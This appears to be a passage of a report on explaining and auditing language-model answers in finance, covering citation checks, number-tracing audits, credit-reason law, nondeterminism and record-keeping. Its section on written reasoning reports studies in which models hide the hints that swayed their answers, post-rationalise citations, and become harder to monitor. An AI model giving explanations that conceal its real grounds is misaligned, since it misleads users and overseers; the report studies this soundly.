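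Suppose the invented company's report also says, "Our operating margin was 15.0%." A system states that the free cash flow margin was 15.0% and cites this sentence. The quotation is accurate and the number is right, but the sentence does not support the answer, because operating margin is operating profit, not free cash flow, divided by revenue. The two margins happen to be equal this year, and a system that works this way will give a wrong answer in any year when they differ.

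A better explanation gives the formula, (operating cash flow − capital expenditure) / revenue, and traces each input to a table cell.

| Input | Value ($ million) | Statement | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 1,240 | Cash flow | Net cash from operating activities | Last financial year |
| Capital expenditure | 310 | Cash flow | Purchases of property, plant and equipment | Last financial year |
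| Revenue | 6,200 | Income | Total revenue | Last financial year |

A reviewer can open three cells and repeat one calculation. If the revenue came from the previous year, the last column would show it.

Checking that a quotation is genuine removes many errors but leaves the ones the table shows. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tested ten small open models on 1,000 questions about recent filings by 45 large US companies. Each question came with three pages. The model had to return a figure, its scale, the page and a quotation, or say that the pages did not contain the figure. The reference answers came from XBRL, the machine-readable tags that companies attach to the figures in their filings. Software accepted an answer that cited a page the model had seen, quoted that page word for word, and gave a figure that appeared in the quotation.

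The best model without extra reasoning, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, answered 82.7% of the 875 answerable questions correctly with evidence that passed every check. Another 36 of its answers passed every check but were wrong, about one in 21 of those that passed. Across all models and settings, there were 16 to 167 such wrong answers per 1,000. Of those given without extra reasoning, 57% had the wrong scale or unit, and 30% used the wrong period or column from the right line. For example, when asked for a Bank of America figure for nine months of 2025, Qwen quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but chose −2,874 instead of 3,145.

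Telling a model that its answer had failed a check and letting it try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points but never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. In 16 of 177 second attempts, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a wrong answer with a valid quotation, because it had found a line that contained its wrong figure. Nandula suggests that a stronger check would also require the column heading and the statement of units.

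Correct answers can have bad citations too. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Number Citation Swaps*, collected 192 calculations by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on questions from FinQA. The result matched the answer key in 170 of them, but 27 of these cited places that did not supply the inputs in the role the question required. This happens easily because filings repeat values. In one case, a stock index stood at $191 in both 2010 and 2011, so 157 / 191 = 0.82 whichever year the citation points to. When the researchers moved citations between cells with equal numbers, a specialised checking model accepted four of six clearly wrong citations and rejected two of six harmless ones. Independent reviewers have not fully confirmed the labels, and the swap test is very small.

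Longer answers need several citations. Long, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FinLFQA*, had finance experts write and annotate answers to 1,008 questions comparing two companies' quarterly reports. For every clause, the experts recorded the paragraphs that support it, the code for any calculation and the financial concepts it uses. *FinLFQA* tested eight models, all of them now old. When GPT-4o answered first and added citations afterwards, it cited 78.1% of the paragraphs the experts had marked, but only 49.0% of the paragraphs it cited were ones they had marked. The 49.0% probably overstates the problem, since a paragraph the experts did not mark may still support the clause. Even so, a reviewer who opens every citation would spend about half the effort on paragraphs the experts did not need.

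A citation can also support a figure without playing any part in producing it. The model may recall $1,240 million from training and then attach a passage that contains the number. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), and found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment lacked faithfulness. The reader cannot tell whether the model used the passage, because the text may be identical either way, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out.

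Whether the system took a figure from the page it cites hardly matters to the reviewer, who only has to check that the cell contains the figure. It matters to a supervisor, who wants to know how the system will answer next time. If the company restates its operating cash flow, a system that reads the filing will report the new figure, while one that answers from memory will keep giving the old figure and citing the page for it.

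### Formulas and programs

In the second kind of explanation, the model writes a short program, or picks a formula from a library, and ordinary software runs it. If the program's output is the answer, the explanation is faithful for the calculation, because nothing else produced the number. Anyone can rerun the program or formula, or change an input to see the effect.

A program shows how the model reached its answer only if the model wrote it before the answer. Long and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote its answer and then the code to justify it, 9.3% of the code ran without an error, compared with 26.3% when it wrote both together. Both rates are poor by today's standards, but the order still matters because code added to a finished answer is another justification after the fact.

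Ko and colleagues stress that a program can also run without errors and still use the wrong formula, input or convention. Their contracts let a person review each formula in advance, but do not explain why the model picked a particular contract and particular values.

The method suits questions whose answers can be calculated. A formula can't show why a system rated a fund unsuitable or classified a paragraph in an annual report as a warning.

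### Tracing every number: NumTrace

Today's leading models make the same kinds of mistake. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, October 2026) audited the numbers in reports written by three agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its 540 questions draw on a fixed collection of 2,163 documents from the US regulator's filings database.

- 120 questions concern the financial statements of 30 large US companies.
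- 200 concern deferred pay that the same companies owe their executives.
- 220 concern Form 13F, a quarterly report in which large investment managers list their shareholdings.

The meaning of a number in Form 13F often depends on rules that are not printed on the page. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until 2 January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since. A group's total may include holdings that affiliated firms report separately.

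Each agent worked in four logged stages. It first wrote up to six searches, each of which returned five passages. It then quoted the lines it needed, chose a scale and a formula for each figure, and wrote a short report with a citation after every number. Scoring software then built a record for each number.

1. It located the cited text in the filing.
2. It recorded what the agent said the number was: whose it was, which quantity, period and unit, and whether it covered one firm or a group.
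3. It determined what the number at that place really is, using the companies' tags or the rules for the form.
4. For a calculated number, it traced every input and repeated the calculation.
5. It noted the first stage at which the agent's log departed from the correct answer.

Every number then received separate verdicts on its value (whether the digits and the arithmetic match the source), its binding (whether the number is what the agent says it is), and its support (whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both the value and the binding).

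One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, the number reported by one firm in the group. The answer passes on value but fails on binding and support, because the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account".

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
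|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers written | 2,301 | 1,407 | 1,979 |
| Share that the software could not score | 36.8% | 4.3% | 20.8% |
| Value correct (of scored numbers) | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Binding correct (of scored numbers) | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Source supports the number (of scored numbers) | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Right number, wrong account (of scored numbers) | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

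The second row is the closest measure of numbers that nobody could trace. Over all three agents it comes to 1,318 of 5,687 numbers, or 23%. These numbers are not necessarily wrong or invented. In most cases the cited passage held no figure that the researchers had catalogued in advance, and the number answered none of their questions, so the software had nothing to compare it with. Combining the rows shows that the audit confirmed support for about 58% of all the numbers Claude wrote, 89% of GPT's and 62% of DeepSeek's. Claude wrote far more numbers than GPT, and many of them may have been accurate background.

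Between 68% and 82% of each agent's failures were "wrong account" errors, a broad category that includes errors of scale and correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Bad copying was seldom the cause. Excluding calculated results that only missed the reference value, "wrong account" errors still make up 54% to 72% of the remaining failures. Asked for ExxonMobil's debt due within a year, GPT-6 Astra gave $4,892 million, the balance sheet figure for long-term debt due within a year. The full amount was $4,955 million, including $63 million of bank loans. In 37 cases the number matched the correct answer but came from the wrong place. For example, one agent took Apple's limit on deferred salary from the 2024 document instead of the 2022 one, though the limit was 50% in both.

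Binding was least accurate for group totals, at 42% to 49%, compared with 88% to 100% for a single manager's holding on the same form. Only nine groups were usable, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The study is weaker evidence of how the models compare than the table might suggest, because Claude and GPT each declined about 17% to 18% of the items while DeepSeek declined only 3.3%, and the three ran through different interfaces. The fixed search also limited the models, since in a trial with standard queries it found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions.

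The audit software had faults of its own, and fixing them raised Claude's binding rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change in Claude's reports. A financial analyst then checked 360 numbers by hand and found an overall binding rate of 88.0%, compared with the software's 90.6%. A firm that builds such an audit should therefore have people check the software before trusting its rates.

### Written reasoning

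Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and any model will give an explanation if asked. Models generate explanations the same way they generate answers, by producing likely text, so a fluent explanation of why the margin is 15.0% also needs to be checked.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which written reasoning can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. It may need to write out steps to carry out a computation, although the words do not describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

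*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. The experiments biased multiple-choice questions either by giving examples in which the correct option was always (A) or by having the user suggest an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 shifted towards the favoured option. The suggested answer reduced accuracy the most, by about 36 percentage points for GPT-3.5 in one setting. The models' step-by-step explanations hardly ever mentioned the bias and gave other reasons for the wrong option.

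Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested reasoning models by planting six kinds of hint in questions, such as a suggested answer from a user or a value in the file's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed that it had used the hint in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a reviewer should not take length as a sign that an explanation is complete.

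*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The admission rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size. When the hint was a user's opinion, the rate was 53.9%. An analyst who adds "I think it's about 20%" to the question about free cash flow could therefore receive a full derivation of 20.0% that never mentions the remark.

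Young also found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their private reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers they showed the user. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword count, but the gap is large, and a customer usually sees only the answer. Judging what counts as an acknowledgment is also uncertain. In related work by Young, three ways of classifying the same cases produced rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

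*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models, mainly on judging sentiment and on school mathematics, by removing steps from their reasoning to see whether the answer changed. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74% to 88% on five of six tasks. An unnecessary step may still be true, since a model can often solve an easy problem in more than one way. But when steps are unnecessary, a reviewer cannot conclude that an error in one makes the answer wrong, or that error-free steps make it right.

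A right answer is also poor evidence of sound reasoning. *GRACE* (2026) uses "faithful" in a different sense, to describe reasoning steps that follow from the documents given. Of the chains of reasoning with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, for instance because the model filled the gap from memory and happened to be right. On finance questions, Dai and colleagues found a gap between correct answers and correct reasoning in eight models. Some models picked "none of the above" for unanswerable questions because it was a safe choice, and their explanations gave no valid reason for it.

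The strongest evidence in favour of written explanations comes from a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer to predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and explain why. A second model then had to guess what the first would say about a slightly different person, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

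(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the second model's accuracy from 80% to 84%, they remove 4 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 20%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models in the study, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model's own explanations also helped more than those another model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

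About 6% to 9% of the leading models' explanations, and up to 15% of the smallest models', misled every predictor. GPT-5.2, for example, explained one choice in a moral dilemma by a principle of not intervening, but intervened when the researchers swapped the sexes of the people at risk. The average gain in prediction supports using explanations as clues about a model's general behaviour. This is more useful to a supervisor than to a customer, because an average gain does little for an applicant whose own explanation is false.

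The results of hint tests and prediction tests can both be right, because hint tests find failures that researchers provoke and prediction tests measure how useful explanations are in ordinary cases. A firm would want both kinds of result for the model it uses. According to Davies and Bearman, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a full set of faithfulness tests. They also note OpenAI's statement that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so newer models will not necessarily give better explanations.

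### Which inputs mattered

The fourth kind of explanation measures how the model's output responds to changes in the input, without relying on the model's own explanation. For answers from documents, *SelfCite* (2025) describes a method called ContextCite. Software removes random sets of sentences from the text, measures each time how probable the model's original answer still is, and fits a simple equation that gives every sentence a weight. If the probability of "15.0%" falls sharply whenever the row for capital expenditure is missing, that row gets a high weight. This is evidence that the model used the row, which an ordinary citation cannot provide, but it doesn't show that the row was the right one to use. Revenue from the wrong year would also get a high weight if the model used it.

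For credit models, lenders use a related method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs according to a rule from game theory. Suppose a model refuses 20% of applicants on average and puts one applicant's probability of refusal at 65%. SHAP might attribute the 45-point difference to her debts (+30), her short credit history (+20) and her income (−5). LIME, the other common method, fits a simple model to the cases closest to hers and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

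LIME and SHAP can disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared them on a credit risk model. Their lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common but ordered them differently. LIME ranked owning a home outright first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. These rankings cover many applicants, but if the same happened for one person, the main reason given for a refusal would depend on which method the bank used.

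Asking a language model which inputs mattered does not reliably show which ones did. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), models classified financial records and also stated whether each input counted for or against. Statements from Google's Gemma-2-9B agreed with SHAP estimates of each input's effect 50.0% of the time, and 57.2% when the model also had to give reasons. The model probably judges inputs by their names, so it calls "income" favourable because the word sounds favourable, whatever effect the input had.

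Some institutions use a language model only to turn SHAP values into sentences for staff or customers. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that the resulting text can be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. Such errors are easier to guard against than unfaithful reasoning, because software can compare the factors in the text with the SHAP values before the institution sends it.

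### Legal duties to give reasons

United States and European Union law both give individuals a right to reasons for credit decisions, and both come close to requiring a faithful explanation.

In the United States, the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score, or citing internal policy, is not enough. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must relate to and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

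An unfaithful explanation can therefore break the rule even if it sounds reasonable. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's bank statements and the bank refuses the loan. The letter repeats the model's explanation, "insufficient income", but irregular deposits actually led to the refusal. The applicant then tries to raise her income when she should have explained the deposits.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained how this applies to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons, and in Circular 2023-03, that they may not simply tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. The bureau withdrew dozens of older guidance documents in May 2025. But circulars are only guidance, and the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it applies whether or not a circular is in force.

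In the leading European case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this right requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or an algorithm is not sufficient. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

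That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, such as "With €200 less in monthly debt payments, you would have passed." A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. That right covers decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU Court of Justice had already ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

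The formula that satisfies the reviewer is therefore legally inadequate for the customer. Neither duty applies to the analyst's 15.0%, because that answer is not a decision about a person.

### When a faithful explanation is out of reach

None of the four methods fully explains why a large language model generated a particular sentence, so supervisors must decide whether firms may use such models anyway.

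In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) propose that supervisors recognise a trade-off between a model's explainability and its performance, as long as banks assess and control the risks through safeguards such as data governance, close monitoring and human oversight. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. Existing rules on model risk often presuppose that a bank can explain its models, but the available techniques can be inaccurate and unstable when applied to complex ones. A strict requirement to explain them could keep out models that manage risk better than simpler ones. Where a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests that supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of exposure or set a minimum for the resulting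 capital requirement.

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* that such decisions should use models people can read directly. An explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also argues that for structured data, such as income, debts and payment history, a readable model often predicts about as well as an opaque one. In those cases a lender loses little accuracy by using the readable model, and has little reason to refuse people credit with a system it cannot explain.

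The strict position has a newer version for agents. Zhu and colleagues build on a proposal that an agent in a rule-bound field should not act until its record has passed a check, and they suggest releasing a number only if its origin proves that it means what the agent says. In their own data, a gate that released only the numbers their audit could confirm would have withheld about 42% of Claude's numbers, 11% of GPT's and 38% of DeepSeek's, many of them probably correct.

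Much of the disagreement is about whether a readable model could replace the opaque one. In consumer credit it could, and applicants have a legal right to reasons, so Rudin's argument is hard to rebut there. Human oversight and monitoring may keep a lender's overall error rate low, but a refused applicant still doesn't learn from them what to change. No readable model can search a 200-page filing and answer in plain English, so a ban on opaque models would end that use.

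In financial question answering, unlike credit scoring, an answer can be checked even if the model can't be. A reviewer can confirm that a cell in the cash flow statement contains 1,240 without knowing why the model opened that statement. A firm can reasonably let an opaque model find and read documents if code does the calculation and every input can be traced to a cell.

This does not extend to questions of judgement, such as whether a company's management sounds less confident than last year. The reviewer has no cell to open, and the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. That leaves only the Financial Stability Institute's safeguards, and the share of errors caught by human oversight, the one most firms rely on, is unknown. The reviewer does better to form a view from the filing before reading the model's explanation, which may be persuasive but false.

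## Records that let an answer be reconstructed

A reviewer who doubts the 15.0% today can open the cash flow statement and repeat the division. A year later, the company may have restated its figures, the supplier may have retired the model, and the analyst may have left the firm. An auditor then depends on whatever the firm stored when the answer was produced.

The auditor has to establish who asked the question and for what use, which documents and instructions the system had, how it used them to produce the figure, and what the analyst saw and did with the answer. To trust the record, she must also check that it is complete and unaltered.

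### The contents of a sufficient record

This is a record of the answer about the invented company, with equally invented names, dates and version numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User and purpose | Analyst 4417, credit research; figure for an internal note |
| Question | "What was the company's free cash flow margin last year?" |
| System prompt | Version 23, full text, including the firm's definition of free cash flow |
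| Model and version | Model name in the request, identifier in the response, 12 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 2,000 tokens, as sent to the supplier |
| Passages and document versions | Form 10-K filed on 20 February 2026, with its hash; text of the cash flow statement (page 61) and income statement (page 58) |
| Tool calls and results | One filing search (three results), two page requests, one calculator call, each with its input and output |
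| Calculation | (1,240 − 310) / 6,200 = 0.15 |
| Answer shown | "15.0% for the 2025 financial year", with the definition and three citations |
| Checks | All three inputs match their table cells; recalculation gives the same result |
| Reviewer's decision | Analyst 2093 accepted the answer unchanged at 11:05 |

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the firm sends to the model with every question. If the firm later rewrote it so that free cash flow excludes lease payments, the same model reading the same filing would answer 14.0%, and an auditor without version 23 could not tell why the answer had changed.

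A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. By comparing hashes, the auditor can confirm that she has the same filing the system used. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a firm cannot explain a change from the hash alone, so the record also needs the text of the passages.

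The log should record the settings the software sent. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature (the setting for randomness) of zero, although the requests had not set one. The same software filled in a default decision whenever it found none in the model's text, and it did not log which decisions were defaults. An auditor could not have noticed either fault from the logs.

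### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it picks one. At a temperature above zero, the pick is partly random, so two runs can differ. Most commercial services do not give identical answers to identical requests even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable piece and the answers should match.

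Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces different answers to the same prompt mainly to batching. A supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can change the result because computers store a limited number of digits. With three digits, 4 + 1,240 rounds to 1,240, and subtracting 1,240 leaves 0, whereas 4 + (1,240 − 1,240) is 4. Such differences are usually harmless, but when two candidate words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that word.

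An AI developer sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were the same. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

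LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used open program for running models, adopted the method. The method still does not guarantee the same text years later, because other hardware or software versions can give other values, as Thinking Machines Lab notes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also change the responses. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

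Suppliers can also change the model, or the software that runs it, without changing the name customers use. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) mentions a fault Anthropic disclosed in September 2025, in which a wrongly compiled program produced random anomalies at certain batch sizes. A log that recorded only the model's name would not have shown the fault.

Documents change too. If the invented company restates last year's revenue from $6,200 million to $5,800 million, a system that combines the restated revenue with the old cash flows will answer 16.0%. Even if the filing stays the same, adding documents to the index can push the right passage out of the search results.

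### How much answers vary

Khatchadourian and Franco, who work at IBM, ran five models 16 times on each of three tasks: questions about the annual reports of three large banks, queries to a database, and summaries for clients. They counted outputs as identical only if every character matched. The table gives the share of identical outputs.

| Model | Bank reports, temperature 0 | Bank reports, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 |
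|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Answers to questions about filings varied most, while database queries, which have a fixed form, hardly varied except with GPT-OSS. With only sixteen runs, chance could have affected these results considerably. At temperature 0.2, Qwen's share of identical answers about the bank reports was 56% with one request at a time, 94% with four at once and 56% with sixteen at once.

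Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that large models are unsuitable for regulated work because variation at that scale comes from the architecture. Thinking Machines Lab's result contradicts this, since changing the software made a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS 120B fully repeatable. IBM also makes Granite, one of the two models in the top tier. A bank that followed the advice would give up accuracy for repeatability that the law does not clearly require. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, which is a looser standard than character-for-character identical output. Two answers that both give 15.0% but word the definition differently would fail the IBM test.

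A model can also repeat a wrong answer. In a later experiment with a small Granite model, the rule was to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more between two accounts. Given a difference of 2,000 cents, the model answered "investigate" in all three runs.

### Agents that reach the same decision by different routes

From one run to the next, agents can vary in which tools they call, what they ask for, and what they write. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two models three times on each of 100 invented cases. In half of the cases the agent had to assess an alert about a suspicious transaction, and in the other half an error in financial data. He measured agreement on each case as the share of runs that gave the most common result, so if two of three runs escalate an alert, agreement is two thirds.

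| What the runs had to share | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results of the tools | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three runs. In two of them, it searched the history of earlier fixes and found an entry about 50 similar cases. In the third, it worded the search slightly differently and found nothing. The last row of the table overstates the differences that matter because it also counts free text, such as the agent's reason for escalating.

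The earlier *Replayable Financial Agents*, which used older models, counted the cases in which every run agreed. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run on 84% of the data errors, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. When a trade had a negative price, all three runs quarantined the record, but only one called the tool that alerts a person. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss that difference.

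Such percentages depend on the number of runs. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that k runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k, which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Two suppliers' figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of runs.

These cases are synthetic and don't involve filings, where a wrong route more often leads to a visibly different number. But the same lesson applies to the 15.0%. An agent that reads revenue from the company's press release in one run and from the 10-K in the next will give the same answer until the two sources differ.

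### Gaps in the record

*DFAH-Bench* also tests whether incomplete logs can be detected. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 agent runs and deleted either the first tool call or all the tool calls from each. Agreement between runs stayed perfect, because every record lacked the same thing. A check for required tools flagged only the 24 runs in which the task required them. Comparing each record with a separate list, which the tool software had kept as each call finished, exposed all 48 deletions without a false alarm.

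A firm can copy this by having the search engine and the calculator keep their own logs. In the experiment, the same running program produced both lists, so a fault in it could have affected both. Logs from separate systems would be stronger evidence.

### Three ways to replay an answer

When a firm tells an examiner that it can replay an answer, it may mean any of three procedures.

| Procedure | What a successful replay establishes | What stays open |
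|---|---|---|
| Replay of the record: the auditor goes through the stored fields in order | What the system received, did and showed, if the record is complete | Whether those steps were right |
| Replay of the deterministic steps: software runs the stored code on the stored values | The stored inputs and formula do produce the stored answer | Whether the model chose the right inputs and formula |
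| Fresh run: someone puts the question to the system again | Today's system gives the same answer | How the original answer came about |

VerifiQuant, Ko and colleagues' system for checking a question against stored formula contracts, is an example of the second procedure. With each number it stores a "DiagnosticReport" that contains the chosen contract and its version, the other candidates and their search scores, the values the model copied from the text, the checks those values passed and any ambiguity the system handled. If VerifiQuant stops a question, the report gives the rule it applied and the information the user should supply. For the invented company, the stored values would be 1,240, 310 and 6,200, and the contract's code will compute 15.0% from them on any later date, even if the language model no longer exists.

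The guarantee covers only the code. If the model had copied a value from the wrong column, every replay would repeat the error, and the auditor would find it only by comparing the stored value with the filing. Ko and colleagues also log the model's choice of contract and values, but they do not promise that a new run from the original text would make the same choices.

Stored files need to be organized so that an auditor can find the evidence in them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes QuantHarness, a system in which agents develop trading strategies. The paper reports a test in which a language model, acting as auditor, received three versions of 44 run records and the same number of look-ups for each. With the files arranged by stage and linked to one another, the model located all the evidence requested, and all 44 decisions could be replayed from the saved proposals. It located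 43.2% of the evidence with the same files unarranged and 27.6% with only the final files, and no decisions could be replayed in either case. A human auditor might do better with unarranged files, but would need more time.

Running the question again is the easiest procedure but often the least informative. If the original answer was 15.0% and the new run gives 14.0%, the cause could be a new prompt, a new model, a restated filing or a different batch size, and the original could still be right. *Replayable Financial Agents* separates a live rerun, in which the tools return today's data, from a controlled rerun with frozen data, which rules out changed documents as the cause. Saving the old tool responses is not enough for a controlled rerun, because the agent may make a call that has no saved response. The firm also needs a rule for handling such calls.

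### Auditable by Construction

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) focuses on recording why the search chose each passage. Its system stores filings as a graph, with labelled links between companies, filings, pages, passages, periods and financial concepts. The test questions included one about Amazon's net income in the 2019 financial year.

1. The software finds starting points in the question (Amazon, net income, 2019) and records why each one matches.
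2. It follows the links from these points. Each path has a score that falls with every step, and the software drops paths below 45% of the best score at that distance.
3. It excludes every passage from another company.
4. It ranks the remaining passages by a weighted sum, in which word matches count for 45%, and gives the best ones to the model.

For the Amazon question, the log contained 16 accepted steps and 441 rejected ones, with the threshold and reason for each. It listed the correct page of the 2019 report first, followed by two passages from 2017. An ordinary word search put a page from Nike's report first, and its log contained only similarity scores. Both systems gave the right answer, $11,588 million.

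Lunyakin compared the systems on 145 questions from FinanceBench, all with the same small model.

| | Word search | Graph without concepts | Lunyakin's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 11.7% | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| Agreement of citations with the reference (F1) | 46.3 | 48.8 | 51.5 |
| Passages from the wrong company | 16.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Passages from the wrong period | 23.0% | 28.2% | 20.5% |

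Lunyakin reports that the graph did not make the answers more accurate. Correctness was low throughout, partly because the scoring was strict and the model small. Citations improved, but about half still did not match the reference. Lunyakin concedes that an ordinary search engine could also filter by company, and the comparison did not include one that does. One passage in five came from the wrong period, a serious error in financial reporting, because the system requires the company to match but only prefers a matching period.

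The search returned identical results for all 145 questions when run a second time. Lunyakin names two gaps in the log. It doesn't record why a passage was dropped in the final ranking, and the path check confirms only that the software recorded a path, not that the path is valid. The paper relies on the 2011 American model risk guidance, which the agencies had withdrawn four months earlier.

### A pipeline that keeps every intermediate file

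*An Auditable LLM-RAG Architecture for Financial Document Intelligence and Decision Support* (Cosentino, Squillace and Marozzo, *Future Internet*, May 2026) describes a system that logs each document's progress through five states: uploaded, normalised (converted to clean text), analysed, indexed and ready. The system records the time, outcome and files of every change of state. It cuts the text into overlapping passages of 768 tokens and stores each with its position in the document and a hash. For each answer, it also keeps the five passages that the model received, their search scores and the results of automatic checks.

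They tested the archive on questions about 47 documents that they had not used in development, and deliberately interrupted the processing 30 times.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Statements with at least one citation | 98.7% |
| Citations that lead to a stored passage and its position | 97.8% |
| Answers with all scores, checks and output files | 99.1% |
| Documents with a complete log of states | 99.4% |
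| Interruptions after which processing resumed without duplicates | 29 of 30 |

These rates are high, but about one citation in 45 doesn't lead to a source. The answer about the invented company needs three citations, and if failures are independent, all three would work about 94% of the time. The most common fault was a missing citation for a secondary sentence.

One of the automatic checks accepts a number only if it appears in a retrieved passage, which works badly for calculated answers. The 15.0% comes from a division and may not appear in the filing, so a correct answer could fail. If the passages included the operating margin, which is also 15.0%, the number would pass for the wrong reason. Logging the calculation solves this better than searching for matching digits.

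Both designs cover documents and passages thoroughly. Neither test covered the user's purpose or the reviewer's decision, and neither had an auditor reconstruct an answer. Both papers leave studies with finance professionals to future work.

### What American brokers have to keep

Much of this record goes beyond what the law clearly requires. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long it must keep them. FINRA Rule 4511 requires members to follow both, and to keep records required by FINRA's own rules for six years if no other period applies. Under Rule 17a-4, brokers must keep communications for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. Electronic archives must either prevent changes or keep an audit trail from which the firm can restore the original.

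The rule on communications covers those a broker sends or receives that relate to its "business as such", including internal memoranda. The phrase is undefined, as FINRA acknowledged in a consultation question quoted in *Robert Cruz Comment On Regulatory Notice 25-07*, but some cases are clear.

| Situation | Position |
|---|---|
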